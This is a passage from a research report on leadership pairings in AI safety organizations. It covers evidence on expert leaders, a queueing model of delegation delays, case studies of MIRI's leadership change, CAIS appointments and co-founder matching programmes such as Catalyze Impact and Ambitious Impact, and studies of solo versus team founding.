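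Hardly anyone in the exchange defended starting a research organization with no research judgment on the founding team. It is harder to settle whether the operator needs it too. Nanda's position is compatible with only one founder having it, but Kidd's remark about small start-ups raises a difficulty, because an operator who contributes to everything will also make decisions about research. One commenter guessed that the field makes too little use of teams that combine researchers and non-researchers, but also observed that people with a strong understanding of research had built its most influential organizations. These are all impressions of organizations that people remember, and nobody in the exchange counted the failures.

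### Studies of expert leaders

Researchers outside AI safety have tested whether organizations do better under leaders who are experts in the work. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, Goodall (2009) studied 157 heads of 55 British universities. She counted each head's lifetime citations and adjusted for the large differences in citation rates between disciplines. She then looked at how many of each university's departments later earned top grades in the national research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001.

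The ten universities that improved most between 1992 and 2001 had been led by heads whose adjusted scores averaged 9.6, compared with 3.1 at the ten that improved least. Across all the universities, a head's score ten points higher was associated with a gain of about 2.4 more top-rated departments over the nine years. The relationship also held from 1992 to 1996, but from 1996 to 2001 it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

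The time lag makes it less likely that success attracted famous scholars. Goodall also found that a university's results in 1992 did not predict how highly cited its head was in 2001. But a governing body that had decided to put research first might appoint a distinguished scholar and also spend more on hiring professors, who could be responsible for the improvement. Goodall could not test whether performance changed when the head did, because older citation data were unavailable.

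Khoo, Perotti and colleagues, in *Vice-Chancellor Narcissism and University Performance*, did study changes of university head, but they looked at narcissism, which they measured by the size of the head's signature. They found that research and teaching got worse after a highly narcissistic head took over. This is better evidence that the head affects a university's research, but it doesn't show that the head has to be a good researcher.

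Goodall interviewed 26 university heads in Britain and the United States, who gave several explanations for the pattern. They said scholars had more credibility with professors, understood the work, and found it easier to demand high standards that they had met themselves. Several heads spent much of their time on recruitment, and one recalled that leading scholars would ask who else was in the department. Most of these heads were scholars themselves, so they had reason to think well of scholars as leaders.

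This is some support for making the research lead the chief executive in a pairing, but it is weaker evidence about the second-in-command. Nearly all the heads had already managed something large, such as a faculty or a major laboratory, and Goodall stressed that scholarship cannot replace management skill.

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) found, in about 27,000 survey responses from young Americans in ordinary workplaces, that workers who rated their supervisor as more competent were also more satisfied with their jobs. The difference between the lowest and highest ratings corresponded to almost a full point on a four-point satisfaction scale. To better test whether competence affects satisfaction, the researchers followed people who stayed in the same job at the same workplace. When the supervisor's rating rose by one step on a four-step scale, satisfaction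 rose by 0.12 points.

That comparison rules out differences between cheerful and gloomy people, and between good and bad workplaces, as explanations. It can't fully rule out changes in mood, since a worker who becomes happier may rate both the job and the boss more highly. As Artz and colleagues acknowledged, the study didn't assign supervisors at random. Job satisfaction is also only weakly related to research quality, though it may affect whether researchers stay.

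A smaller British survey of about 1,600 workers is more relevant to operators because it asked both whether supervisors could do the worker's job and whether they knew their own job well. When Artz and colleagues considered both answers together, a one-step better rating for knowing their own job was associated with 0.28 more points of satisfaction on a seven-point scale, compared with only 0.06 for being able to do the worker's job. This is somewhat reassuring for an operator who is good at finance, contracts and hiring processes, although in many workplaces supervisors have to understand the workers' jobs to be good at their own.

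### What a pair can do about it

The simplest remedy is for the research lead to keep control of hiring researchers, including the first screening. In the invented example, reading 100 applications for ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. If the lead screened as well as the good screener, reading and interviews would total 95 hours, compared with 126 hours of interviews after the poor screener, and the lead would see eight strong candidates instead of six. Another researcher could do the reading if the lead had no time. The operator would still handle scheduling, payments and offers. This remedy does little about a failing project, because the person in charge of hiring often believes in it.

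Outside advisers are more useful there because their salaries don't depend on the project and they can compare it with others they have seen. But an operator who can't judge research also can't easily judge advisers, and may choose people with impressive titles. MATS relies heavily on a committee of experts to select its mentors, and Kidd admitted that choosing the committee introduces some bias. Jeremy thought that deferring to committees made it easy to avoid responsibility for the choice of research, but credited Kidd and his colleagues with defending their decisions directly. Kidd's answer to groupthink was to include people who disagree with one another and require them to declare conflicts of interest.

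Advice also has to affect decisions. Redwood's funders warned its chief executive several times, but the growth continued. One way to give advisers more influence is to ask them, before a project starts, what result it must produce by what date to continue. An operator can check whether the project has produced that result without understanding every experiment. A fixed date will sometimes end a project that is only slow, so the advisers should be able to extend it after looking at the evidence.

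The most ambitious remedy is for the operator to learn the field. Brockman's account from 2019 gives some idea of what that takes, although he was an engineer rather than an operator in charge of finance or hiring. Before co-founding OpenAI as its first chief technology officer, he helped the payments company Stripe grow from four employees to roughly 250, according to a profile by AI Engineer. He wanted to become a machine-learning expert but made little progress in OpenAI's first three years, partly because his software skills were always in demand. On the Dota project he felt "half blind" and sometimes worked on hard software problems that a small change to the machine learning would have avoided.

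In November 2018 Brockman set aside three months to study. He followed the curriculum OpenAI had written for its own trainees, built small language models and worked through papers line by line. He wrote that the biggest obstacle was accepting that he was a beginner again. Two of OpenAI's leading researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then advised him on a real project. After about nine months he considered himself a practitioner but not a master.

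Few operators have Brockman's advantages. He was already an excellent programmer and worked alongside some of the world's best researchers. The operator of a twelve-person nonprofit would struggle to leave payroll and grant deadlines to someone else for three months. Brockman also learned to build models, which is different from knowing in advance which research is worth doing. Kidd expects strategic knowledge to become more valuable as AI runs more of the experiments, so an operator starting now might do better to study research plans and results than to learn to program.

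A smaller goal for an operator would be to ask better questions, such as which version of the code produced a result and whether the team kept last week's result for comparison. Brockman's first machine-learning project had trouble with both.

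## What goes wrong when the researcher will not delegate?

A research lead who doubts an operator's research judgment can insist on approving everything. This prevents some mistakes but delays every decision until the lead can review it. The operator is held responsible for results without the authority to produce them, and a capable operator may leave. The lead also loses research time, which was a main reason to have an operator in the first place.

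No operator in AI safety seems to have publicly blamed a departure on a research lead who would not delegate. The public accounts mostly describe overloaded founders, which is a related but different problem.

### Decisions that wait for one person

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly delays can grow. If a leader can make *m* decisions a week and is asked for *a*, the mean time from request to decision is 1/(*m* − *a*) weeks.

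To see why, let *T* be the mean time. In the long run, the average number of pending decisions is *aT*. For example, if eight arrive each week and each is pending for half a week, an average of four are pending. A new decision waits for those ahead of it and then takes its own turn, and each turn lasts 1/*m* weeks on average. So *T* = (*aT* + 1)/*m*, which rearranges to *T* = 1/(*m* − *a*).

For a leader who can make ten decisions a week, the formula gives these results:

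| Decisions arriving per week | Capacity in use | Mean time to a decision | Mean number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 48% | 0.19 weeks | 0.9 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |

When the leader's load rises from 8 decisions a week to 9.5, the delay becomes four times as long. At 9.5 the leader has almost no spare time, so the backlog from one bad week takes months to clear. If the leader hands half of these decisions to the operator, each remaining decision takes about one working day.

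The operator's half of the decisions also has to wait. If the operator had time for only six a week, each would take 0.8 weeks on average, including the wait. The average across both people would then be about half a week, still only a quarter of the original delay.

The model assumes that decisions arrive at random and take random amounts of time (most are quick and a few are very slow), and that the leader handles them in order at a constant average speed. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a question and that this has gone on long enough for the averages to settle. If decisions arrived evenly and all took the same time, no queue would form until more than ten arrived each week. Real leaders deal with urgent matters first and hurry when the queue grows, and their staff may give up asking. The exact figures won't match any real organization, but delays probably rise steeply as a leader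 runs out of spare time.

Delegation can also free time for research. If each decision takes two hours, a leader who reserves half of a 40-hour week for decisions can make ten. When 9.5 arrive each week and the leader hands over half, the leader could use 6.5 of the reserved hours for research and still answer the remaining decisions in half a week on average. Without delegation, using those 6.5 hours for research would leave time for only 6.75 decisions a week, and the backlog would grow by almost three every week.

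These gains disappear if the leader reviews each of the operator's decisions as slowly as before. Occasional referrals do little harm. If the operator referred one in five decisions to the leader, the leader's mean time would rise only from 0.19 to 0.23 weeks.

### Responsibility without authority

Delays add up when one result needs several approvals. Suppose an operator has three months to fill a post and needs the research lead to approve the job description, the shortlist and the offer. If each approval takes two weeks, together they take six of the thirteen weeks, compared with a week and a half if each takes half a week. If the best candidate accepts another job while the offer awaits approval, the operator has missed the target even if they did all their own work on time.

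*Operations in AI safety*, an operations worker's account of a year in the field, warns that people will bring an operator many tasks that all sound important. The operator has to work out which ones matter and do those first. An operator who needs the lead's permission to set priorities can't do this, and may spend much of the week chasing the lead for answers.

An experienced operator in that position can probably find another job. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys in which AI safety organizations said senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. Operators with fewer options are more likely to stay, so over several years a lead who never delegates could end up with weaker operators and better reasons to check their work. This is plausible, but there are no public data on how often it happens.

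Losing an operator may also do less harm than the surveys imply. A former COO of Rethink Priorities, who served for four years as its staff grew from about 10 to more than 100, wrote on a forum that operations roles were easier to fill than others.

### What operators and founders report

In 2026, an operator with twelve years' experience in other sectors published a list of mistakes that new organizations make in their first year. They put off setting up a board and deciding who makes which decisions, neglect basic legal and financial work, and have no regular way of coordinating. Everything then has to go through the founder. They also hire to fill the most visible gap, when a researcher who founds an organization may most need someone to take over operations. The operator acknowledged being new to AI safety and having no first-hand stories from its organizations, so the list is evidence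 about young nonprofits in other fields.

Andrew Draganov writes in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* that he joined to help with a grant application, and his job grew as more things needed doing. By June 2026 he was both research lead and programme manager of a team of eight. He was happy with the people he had hired, but thought he had wasted a lot of time chasing leads of varying usefulness. The team was advertising for a communications and operations associate, and for a senior generalist to help build and run the team. The generalist's title would be programme manager, so Draganov presumably planned to hand over that part of his job.

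Another founder, who closed a start-up for automating safety research in 2026, described building the organization, doing the research engineering and running the cloud computing, often alone. The founder seldom thought anything was good enough to show to others and so kept adding features, and a friend then couldn't work out how to use the product. High standards can delay work much as a queue of approvals does. But the founder also blamed slow grant decisions and competition from the big AI companies, and had worked with two co-founders, one after the other, and parted with both. The founder's last budget proposal, for $1 million, included a half-time COO, but the funder turned it down, citing a lack of research experience.

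Outside help doesn't solve everything. The founder of Formation Research spent only about 5 percent of working time on legal matters but still needed around nine months of full-time work to make solid progress. In *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, the founder advises others not to take on everything just because they can.

First-hand accounts by COOs are rarer and more guarded. Chris Akin told the Foresight Institute that the job at Apollo was to build the infrastructure that lets researchers do their best work. Akin didn't say how Hobbhahn had handed that work over, or whether they had ever disagreed about it. Malo Bourgon of MIRI is the most candid COO.

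### MIRI's change of chief executive

MIRI gave Bourgon, its operator, most of the daily work years before it gave him the top job. By the time he became COO in March 2016, he had worked there for four years and had coordinated its first research workshops, worked out how to hire researchers from abroad and built its fundraising systems. As second-in-command, he took over finances, events, internal systems and supervision of the operations team. Nate Soares, then executive director, expected this to free up time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research.

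MIRI made Bourgon chief executive and Soares president in June 2023, after trying the arrangement from February. It said the new titles partly reflected what the two had been doing for years, since Soares had concentrated on research and high-level strategy while Bourgon handled much of the day-to-day management. Bourgon was also taking on much more authority over decisions.

Soares called the change largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", but he gave other reasons too. Morale had been low, and he had seen few hopeful paths ahead. He thought Bourgon was better placed to use the political and social openings that growing public awareness of AI had since created. MIRI was also making policy and communications its main focus, which would have been a good reason to reconsider its leadership even if the two had divided their work perfectly.

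In a public comment on the announcement, Bourgon wrote that over about seven years as COO he had taken on more and more of a chief executive's usual work. Soares was still clearly in charge, though, and had a large effect on the culture. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had once been most optimistic about, and they showed their despair openly, which Bourgon thought had been hard on the organization. He considered himself better suited to some of the work of leading people, and hoped to raise morale.

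Soares had handed over many tasks, so he is a poor example of a researcher who refused to delegate. But a chief executive also influences morale, and an operator can't take that over as a task, so changing it may require a new chief executive. Both men supported the change of chief executive and described it in public, so their accounts may leave out some of the friction.

MIRI tends to let people do a job for a while before giving them the title, and the other promotions followed this pattern. Alex Vermeer, who replaced Bourgon as COO, had already been running the operations team for some time. Jimmy Rintjema, the new chief financial officer, had gradually taken over finance and personnel since 2015.

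MIRI also divided authority over research in an unusual way. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical work was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund different research, on top of what the organization funded as a whole. Bourgon, who had risen through operations, could pay for research that the two researchers might not have chosen. But he isn't on the board, while Soares and Yudkowsky hold two of its five seats, according to MIRI's *Team* page, so of the three, only they can vote on who is chief executive.

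### The Center for AI Safety's appointments

The Center for AI Safety has made several senior operations appointments. It advertised for a COO in 2024. In an undated announcement, it named Josué Estrada as COO. Estrada had been COO of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organization, and would lead strategy and operations and build long-term relationships with donors.

On June 29, 2026, the Center for AI Safety (2026) appointed Phil Lau, a former head of operations at Google, as vice president of operations to oversee the operations and programme teams. In *Director, Operations*, the Center also advertised for someone to work under the vice president, manage the operations associates and set up a new office.

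Successive appointments like these do not show a failure to delegate, because growth explains them equally well. The Center cited growth when it announced Estrada's appointment and again when it announced Lau's. The announcement about Lau doesn't mention Estrada, so it is unclear whether Estrada had left by then, or why.

The Center has also given part of its research leadership to someone other than Dan Hendrycks, its executive director. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes a new role in which Kim, an engineer, leads the research mission and organizational strategy. Formally, this delegates the work a research founder might be most reluctant to give up.

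The best hint of a queue is in the Center for AI Safety's May 2026 advertisement for a chief of staff. The Center described an "emerging bottleneck" in turning the president's intentions into finished work, and wanted to be able to run without the president for two weeks or more. But an organization with six departments could easily have this problem even if its president delegates willingly.

### Why a researcher might hold on

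Some choices that look administrative are also research choices. An operator might delete old copies of a partly trained model to save on storage, and so destroy the only record of when the model first behaved deceptively. A cheap one-year computing contract might rule out experiments that need more memory. Even a careful operator might not know what to ask before making either choice.

In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, for example, Habryka guessed that MATS mentors' ratings of participants had risen because more mentors now wanted mainly machine-learning skill. Kidd thought this was basically right, but saw it as a strength. The choice of mentors had therefore also helped decide what counted as a good participant and what kind of researcher the programme would produce.

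Habryka also regretted that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement closely tied to AI safety, had gone many years without a leader with research experience. Kidd was not convinced that researchers should have led it, though he acknowledged that Habryka knew more about the organization.

Handing over a decision also takes time. 80,000 Hours reports that many staff in the field are too busy with urgent problems to want to train newcomers. If a research lead needs 20 hours to teach an operator to make decisions that take the lead one hour a week, the lead recovers that time after 20 weeks. That is a long time for an organization with six months of funding left. The 20 hours are also hardest to find when the lead already has a backlog.

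### What to hand over first

A lead gains from delegating a decision when the time saved is worth more than the expected cost of any extra mistakes. Suppose an hour of the lead's time is worth $200. Delegating a half-hour choice of office software saves $100. If the operator is 5 percentage points more likely to choose badly, and a bad choice costs $300 to fix, the expected loss is only $15. A computing contract might take the lead four hours, worth $800. If the operator is 10 percentage points more likely to make a mistake that costs $50,000, the expected loss is $5,000, so the lead should keep that decision.

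The first decisions to hand over are those that come up often, are easy to reverse and need little research judgment, such as those about payroll, expenses, travel, insurance and routine contracts. Frequency matters because the lead has to teach each kind of decision only once. Payroll and taxes are specialized enough that, according to 80,000 Hours, COOs themselves almost always pass them to staff or outside consultants.

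In less obvious cases, the lead can ask whether the decision affects which experiments the organization can run or who will run them. If it doesn't, the operator can decide, even if it involves a lot of money. If it does but is easy to reverse, the operator can decide and tell the lead afterwards. The lead should keep decisions that affect the research and are hard to undo, such as hiring a senior researcher or promising a funder a particular result.

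The operator needs the authority to make the whole decision, including signing the contract or sending the offer. If the operator only prepares the paperwork, the decision still has to wait for the researcher. The researcher can review a sample of the operator's decisions each month and delegate more if they were sound.

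## Can strangers be matched into a working pair?

Strangers can sometimes be matched into a working pair. Incubators have introduced people who went on to found organizations together and raise money for them. But no incubator seems to have published how many of its pairs were still together a few years later, and most of the experience with matching founders comes from charities outside AI safety. The main attempt within the field launched more organizations with one founder than with several.

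Many researchers would have to look for a co-founder among strangers. Ryan Kidd of MATS was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, and gave it a small grant. He wrote on its fundraising page that he made the grant because many MATS researchers wanted to found organizations, but most had no entrepreneurial experience and knew few suitable co-founders.

### Catalyze Impact's programme

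Catalyze Impact first planned to bring up to 20 people together for one month online and two in London, at a cost of $635,000. It wanted at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs. It later reported raising about $130,000, enough for an "adjusted version", and ran the pilot in the winter of 2024/25.

In its call for applications, Catalyze Impact described three kinds of people it wanted. Technical applicants had experience in research or engineering and a good understanding of AI safety. Operational or entrepreneurial generalists could handle work such as finance, legal matters and contracts, or had founded something before. They knew roughly as much about AI safety as an introductory course teaches. All-rounders had some of both sets of skills. Applicants also needed a rough plan for a research organization or a willingness to join someone who had one.

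The first phase took place online in November and December. Participants worked on projects together, which let them test how well they got along while they developed their research proposals. Towards the end, each participant decided whether to commit to a particular co-founder, and Catalyze judged whether the two were ready for the next phase. In January the teams worked together in London on the first steps of building an organization. Catalyze gave them access to mentors and potential funders, and a stipend if they asked for one.

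Partners had to commit to each other before the programme brought them together in person. They could still separate in January, but by then they had turned down the other candidates. Catalyze Impact had acknowledged in its original proposal that spending time together in person would help people judge a co-founder, and that a smaller group would leave more of them without one.

A researcher is more likely to find a suitable co-founder in a larger group. Suppose a researcher and an operator have a one in ten chance of suiting each other, because they have to agree on many things, from the research agenda to where to live. A researcher who meets eight operators then has a 57 percent chance of finding at least one who is suitable, compared with 34 percent for a researcher who meets four. The real odds would be worse, because two researchers may want the same operator.

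### Sixteen founders and eleven organizations

Catalyze Impact (2025) reports that the pilot drew more than 200 applicants and incubated 11 organizations. By this report's count, Catalyze Impact's announcement lists one founder for seven of the organizations and two or three for each of the other four, for a total of 16 founders.

None of the four teams with more than one founder clearly paired a researcher with an operator. Both founders of Wiser Human, which tests safeguards on AI systems, came from digital risk management. The AI Leadership Collective, which planned to train employees of AI companies, did no research of its own. Netholabs had three founders and Aintelope had two, but Catalyze did not say how either team divided the work. At least five of the seven solo founders had backgrounds in research or engineering, and Catalyze had wanted to find operators for people like them.

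One explanation is that founders arrived with projects already under way. Jonathan Happel started working full-time on TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware, in September 2024, two months before the programme began. The founder of Live Theory was raising money for about four researchers and developers who were already giving the project much of their time. Such founders might want mentors and donors more than a partner. It can also be hard to offer a stranger an equal share in a project that already has a name, a plan and a founder.

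Another possibility is that people tried to find partners and failed. Catalyze didn't report how many pairs formed in the first phase or how many separated. It also seems to have relaxed its requirements. Applicants had read that they would enter the London phase with a co-founder, so either Catalyze let some people continue alone or several pairs broke up before the announcement. The two explanations may each account for some of the seven.

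The count also changed after the announcement. Luthien, which had one founder then, had two by 2026. Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta had separate organizations in the announcement, both aiming to automate safety research with AI agents. By the time Catalyze Impact reported its results, they had co-founded Coordinal Research and raised $110,000. Mehta credited the programme's co-founder matching, among other things, and said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. This is the pilot's clearest successful match, but it joined two researchers who had the same idea.

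Before the pilot, Catalyze set a target that at least three in five participants would find a co-founder through the programme and still be working with that person four months after it ended. Its report on the results gives figures for satisfaction and funding but not for this target. In the announcement, nine of the 16 founders had at least one co-founder, which is just under three in five, and including Coordinal raises the number to 11. Neither figure shows whether Catalyze met the target, because some teams may have formed before the programme and the list omits participants who founded nothing.

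Donors did not require founders to be in pairs. Luthien raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's network of funders within two months of its founding, while Wiser Human, with two founders, raised $15,000. Luthien was still operating in 2026, but Catalyze's published results cover too short a period to show how many of the 11 organizations survived.

Catalyze planned to run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. That could make matching easier if participants already want to work on the same problem. AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting organizations in the field, tried something similar on a smaller scale at a 50-person event in San Francisco, where the hosts grouped guests by the problem they were working on. The community also keeps a database of vetted founders. An evening event can introduce two people, but they have to find out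 for themselves whether they work well together.

### Eleven months faster?

Participants estimated that the pilot had sped up the founding of their organizations by about 11 months on average. At the end of the online phase, 66 percent said it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time, and 85 percent said the same at the end of the London phase.

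These figures show that participants liked the programme, but are weak evidence of what it achieved. To estimate the time saved, founders had to guess how long they would have taken without the programme. They had just spent weeks with the people asking the question, and some had received money through them. Catalyze had also chosen them from a large pool of applicants for their drive, so many might have made quick progress anyway. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would have helped separate the effect of the programme from the quality of its participants.

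The average of 11 months could also hide a lot of variation, since eight guesses of five months and two of 35 would produce it. Catalyze Impact later wrote in a job advert that the programme had either enabled participants to found their organizations or saved them an average of 11 months. If some participants said they would never have founded anything otherwise, they could hardly have given a number of months, so the average may leave them out. The rise from 66 to 85 percent could mean that London was more useful, or that less satisfied people had dropped out before the second survey.

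Even if the 11-month figure is accurate, it covers the whole programme, including the mentors and the money. TamperSec, for example, also had support from three other programmes or funders. The estimate therefore doesn't separate the benefit of matching from the benefit of other support.

### A group that matched itself

An earlier attempt in AI safety ran without an incubator. In April 2022 Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, was looking for people to start a company that would supply better human data for alignment research. *Learning from matching co-founders* (Gruban, 2022) describes how six of those interested spent seven weeks choosing a founding pair from among themselves.

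The participants began by answering 50 questions about how they liked to work, then discussed the answers in one-to-one calls. Nobody ruled anyone out. Over the next five weeks, everyone worked with a different partner each week for 45 minutes. Some pairs invented an assignment, and other pairs carried it out the week after. The schedule covered all 15 possible pairs, so each pair had worked together for only 45 minutes before the group met in London for a weekend.

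At that meeting, two of the six said they weren't considering co-founding at the moment, and another wanted to pursue a different idea. After a day and a half of conversations, everyone revealed their preferences at the same time. Of the three who still wanted to found the company, two had chosen the third. Even after seven weeks of tests, he picked the one he had worked with before, mainly because of that earlier work.

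The new pair interviewed alignment researchers for about six weeks and then dropped the idea. One participant thought the group's big mistake was choosing founders before anyone had done such interviews, when most of them had only a vague picture of the company they were supposed to run.

All six rated the outcome as good, but they were less happy with the process. The 50 questions scored 2.3 out of 5 for usefulness, and the one-to-one meetings in London scored 4.3. One participant wrote that it was surprisingly hard to invent tasks that test people for open-ended work. Any matching programme has this problem, because founding an organization involves months of unclear goals and bad news, and a project short enough to try with several partners includes little of either.

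### Ambitious Impact's longer record

Charity Entrepreneurship, which advised Gruban's group and lent it an office, has much more experience matching co-founders. Now called Ambitious Impact (AIM), it has run its main incubation programme since 2018 and has helped launch more than 50 nonprofits, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Its staff first research promising charity ideas and then recruit people to carry them out. Over eight weeks, participants try different ideas with different partners.

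Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program* page lists 42 partner projects and says alumni name co-founder matching as the most valuable part of the program. In *Why Experienced Founders Should Still Consider Incubators*, a co-founder of AIM compares the method to dance classes where people switch partners and discover mistakes that their last partner had been covering up. By that reasoning, the projects could help even someone who already has a co-founder in mind.

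AIM's method may be hard to copy in AI safety research. When the incubator supplies the idea, neither founder has a stronger claim to it. But a research agenda usually comes from the person who will lead the research, and few good researchers would want to spend years on one that somebody else picked. A matched operator therefore joins a project that the other founder already considers their own.

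AIM does not seem to have published how many of its pairs separated. In an interview with Coefficient Giving, *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, said that about 25 percent of AIM's organizations shut down within two years. She said that when a good idea fails because of the team, a common reason is that the co-founders broke up or worked together badly. AIM now tries to provoke more conflict between participants early in the programme, to see whether they can resolve it constructively or should part quickly.

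The closure rate is a poor substitute for a separation rate, because a charity can close while its founders still get along, or survive after they split. The tuberculosis charity Spiro came out of AIM's programme with two founders in November 2023. In a 2026 forum thread, its chief executive, the founder who stayed, wrote that several AIM charities had lost one founder at around two years and that this seemed to have been right for them, since by then a single leader with a team of executives could make more sense. Other charities, the chief executive wrote, had done well with one founder from the start, and some of these later added a second leader. Spiro raised the $512,000 it was seeking that summer, but its chief executive also wrote that everything still went through one person, whose time was limiting growth.

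Someone who runs a coaching service for charity founders replied in the same thread. The service had worked with 40 or 50 founders, and almost all agreed in hindsight that they had broken up too slowly. In the cases that seemed preventable, the founders had usually kept their unhappiness to themselves until it turned into resentment, and agreeable people were most at risk. The coach added that founders rarely discuss this in public because criticizing a former partner is bad for their careers.

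That helps explain why so little public evidence exists about failed pairs. The coach's sample is still skewed, since it consists of founders who sought help. People whose partnership ended are also likely to think it should have ended sooner, while those who got through a bad year together have no break-up to look back on.

The coach's advice fits with what AIM tells its founders. Charity Entrepreneurship suggests that co-founders meet for perhaps two hours a month, separately from business meetings, to discuss how satisfied they are and how well they are working together. Without a fixed time, they tend to put off that conversation to do urgent work.

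In *How to Successfully Pick a Co-Founder*, Stadler recommends testing a partnership on small pieces of real work, such as a short research summary or an overview of the planned project. Partners should also check that they have similar timetables, because someone who wants to try founding for two years is a bad match for someone planning to stay for ten. Stadler also recommends questionnaires, including 36 questions from research on dating. Gruban's group found its own questionnaire the least useful part of the process, though it may bring out disagreements about money or working hours.

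AIM has had less success in pairing people outside its main programme. It ran two rounds of an incubator for founders who pledged to give away half of what they made from selling their companies. AIM reported in 2026 that 38 founders had launched 24 start-ups. Unless some founders belonged to more than one start-up, at least ten of the start-ups had only one founder from the programme. AIM has ended the incubator, and thinks that incubators focused on a single industry would make co-founders easier to match. The two rounds drew over 3,000 applications, so a large number of applicants doesn't guarantee enough suitable partners.

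Ambitious Impact's next charity round begins in February 2027 and covers only animal welfare. Ambitious Impact promises each participant a co-founder and is adding a funded three-month exploration phase after the eight weeks of training. Pairs will choose their solution during those months, before pitching for funding. They will have worked together for much longer before donors commit to them, and a pair that isn't getting on can separate more easily.

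Even this longer record provides little evidence about whether matching itself works. Giving What We Can writes on its *AIM* page that it knows of no direct evaluation of the programme. AIM's charities also benefit from its research, training and donors, so their successes can't be credited to the pairing alone.

### Hiring the first founder

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) settled on a project and one co-founder before looking for a second. It wanted to turn its support for AI safety groups, many of them at universities, into an independent organization. It first hired Agustín Covarrubias, who spent a couple of months helping to plan the project, and then advertised for a co-founder whose skills would complement his.

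Candidates could see what project they would be joining and who they would work with. CEA expected to pay the person it chose $50 to $80 an hour, if they lived in the United States, for work done before the new organization separated from CEA. It was willing to test candidates by having them run pilot programmes. CEA asked for a commitment of at least six months, but only if the project got enough funding.

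This addresses the mistake that the participant in Gruban's group regretted, because someone had already studied the project before the second founder arrived. A paid pilot is much closer to the real job than an invented assignment. But the second founder starts out behind. Covarrubias had helped plan the project and already had a working relationship with CEA. According to the advertisement, the newcomer would have a big part in refining the plans, but a research lead who used this method to find an operator could easily end up with someone closer to an early employee than a co-founder.

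### Strangers or former colleagues

Working together beforehand reveals things that a matching programme has little time to test, such as whether the other person meets deadlines or admits mistakes. Malo Bourgon worked at MIRI before becoming its COO, so his colleagues had already seen how he worked. When Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, his two co-founders, who had been colleagues at OpenAI, stayed, but one departure can't show that former colleagues stay together longer.

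Ordinary start-ups provide a rough benchmark. Walker (2026), in *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining*, examined 18,920 American companies that began with two founders and raised money from investors. Of those founded in 2017, 25.6 percent had lost a founder by their fourth year. Walker's published figure doesn't separate founders who met through a programme from those who had already worked together, and AIM has published no equivalent figure for its charities.

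Even if pairs of former colleagues lasted longer, that would not prove that matching makes worse pairs. People who worked badly together seldom start an organization together, so most co-founders who are former colleagues already know from long experience that they work well together. Friends may lack that experience. Stadler warns that people who have only spent their free time together don't know how the other behaves at work, and that a conflict could also end the friendship.

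If a researcher has no trusted colleague to ask and meets nobody suitable, Stadler advises starting alone and bringing someone in later rather than settling for a poor match.

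## What do studies of shared leadership in other fields show?

Starting alone may be less of a handicap than investors and incubators often assume. In a study of more than 3,500 crowdfunded ventures, those with one founder were more likely to stay in business than those with two. Research on large companies also gives little support for dividing power exactly equally between two leaders, though unequal pairs can do well. But almost all of this research is about companies, theatres or hospitals, and most of the organizations chose whether to share leadership, so the studies can't show how much a research lead gains from an operator, though they can suggest what to watch for in a pairing.

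### Founding alone or together

In *Sole Survivors*, Greenberg and Mollick (2020) surveyed people who had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter between 2009 and 2015, and compared 3,526 ventures that had become formal organizations. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages and not adjusted for differences between the ventures. A few other ventures had merged or been acquired.

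| Status when surveyed | One founder | Two founders | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating as a business | 66% | 47% | 46% |
| Operating as a nonprofit, artistic or similar venture | 24% | 33% | 36% |
| Not operating | 8% | 18% | 17% |

Greenberg and Mollick then adjusted for the founders' experience, the money they had raised, their industry and other differences. The odds of running a continuing business (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were still 2.6 times as high for solo founders as for teams of three or more. Solo founders also earned somewhat more revenue than pairs. The survival result held when the researchers counted only ventures with some income, so dormant businesses that solo founders had left open don't explain it.

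After adjustment, solo founders had 42 percent lower odds than the larger teams of running a continuing nonprofit or artistic venture. Their nonprofits may have failed more often, or solo founders may just have preferred to start businesses. The survey didn't record whether the ventures that closed had been businesses or nonprofits, so it can't show whether a nonprofit is more likely to survive with one founder or two.

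The main weakness is that founders choose whether to team up. People who can manage alone may do so, leaving those who lack some skill to look for a partner. The researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Only 12 percent of the people they contacted completed the survey, and all of them had already raised money.

Greenberg and Mollick suggest that solo founders avoid arguments with a co-founder and can hire or outsource the skills they lack. A researcher who founded an organization alone and hired a COO a month later would count as a solo founder in their data. The study is therefore not evidence against having an operator, but it raises some doubt about whether the operator has to be a co-founder.

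Investors generally prefer teams. *Solo vs. Co* (Howell and Bingham, 2019) cites Noam Wasserman, who has studied founders' conflicts over roles and control, for the claim that most venture capitalists are reluctant to fund a company with one founder. The paper describes co-founders as a source of both practical help and emotional support. If investors are harder on solo founders, the ones who get funded will tend to be unusually strong, and comparing funded companies will make solo founders in general look better than they are. Kickstarter backers may be less biased against solo founders, but they still choose whom to fund.

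### When mixed skills help

A research lead usually wants an operator because the two have different skills. In *The Contingent Effects of Top Management Teams on Venture Performance*, Eesley, Hsu and Roberts (2014) tested whether such a mix helps, using a survey of 2,067 companies founded by graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They counted how many kinds of work the founders covered at the start: technology, finance, sales and marketing, and everything else. They considered a company successful if it later went public or was acquired on reasonably good terms.

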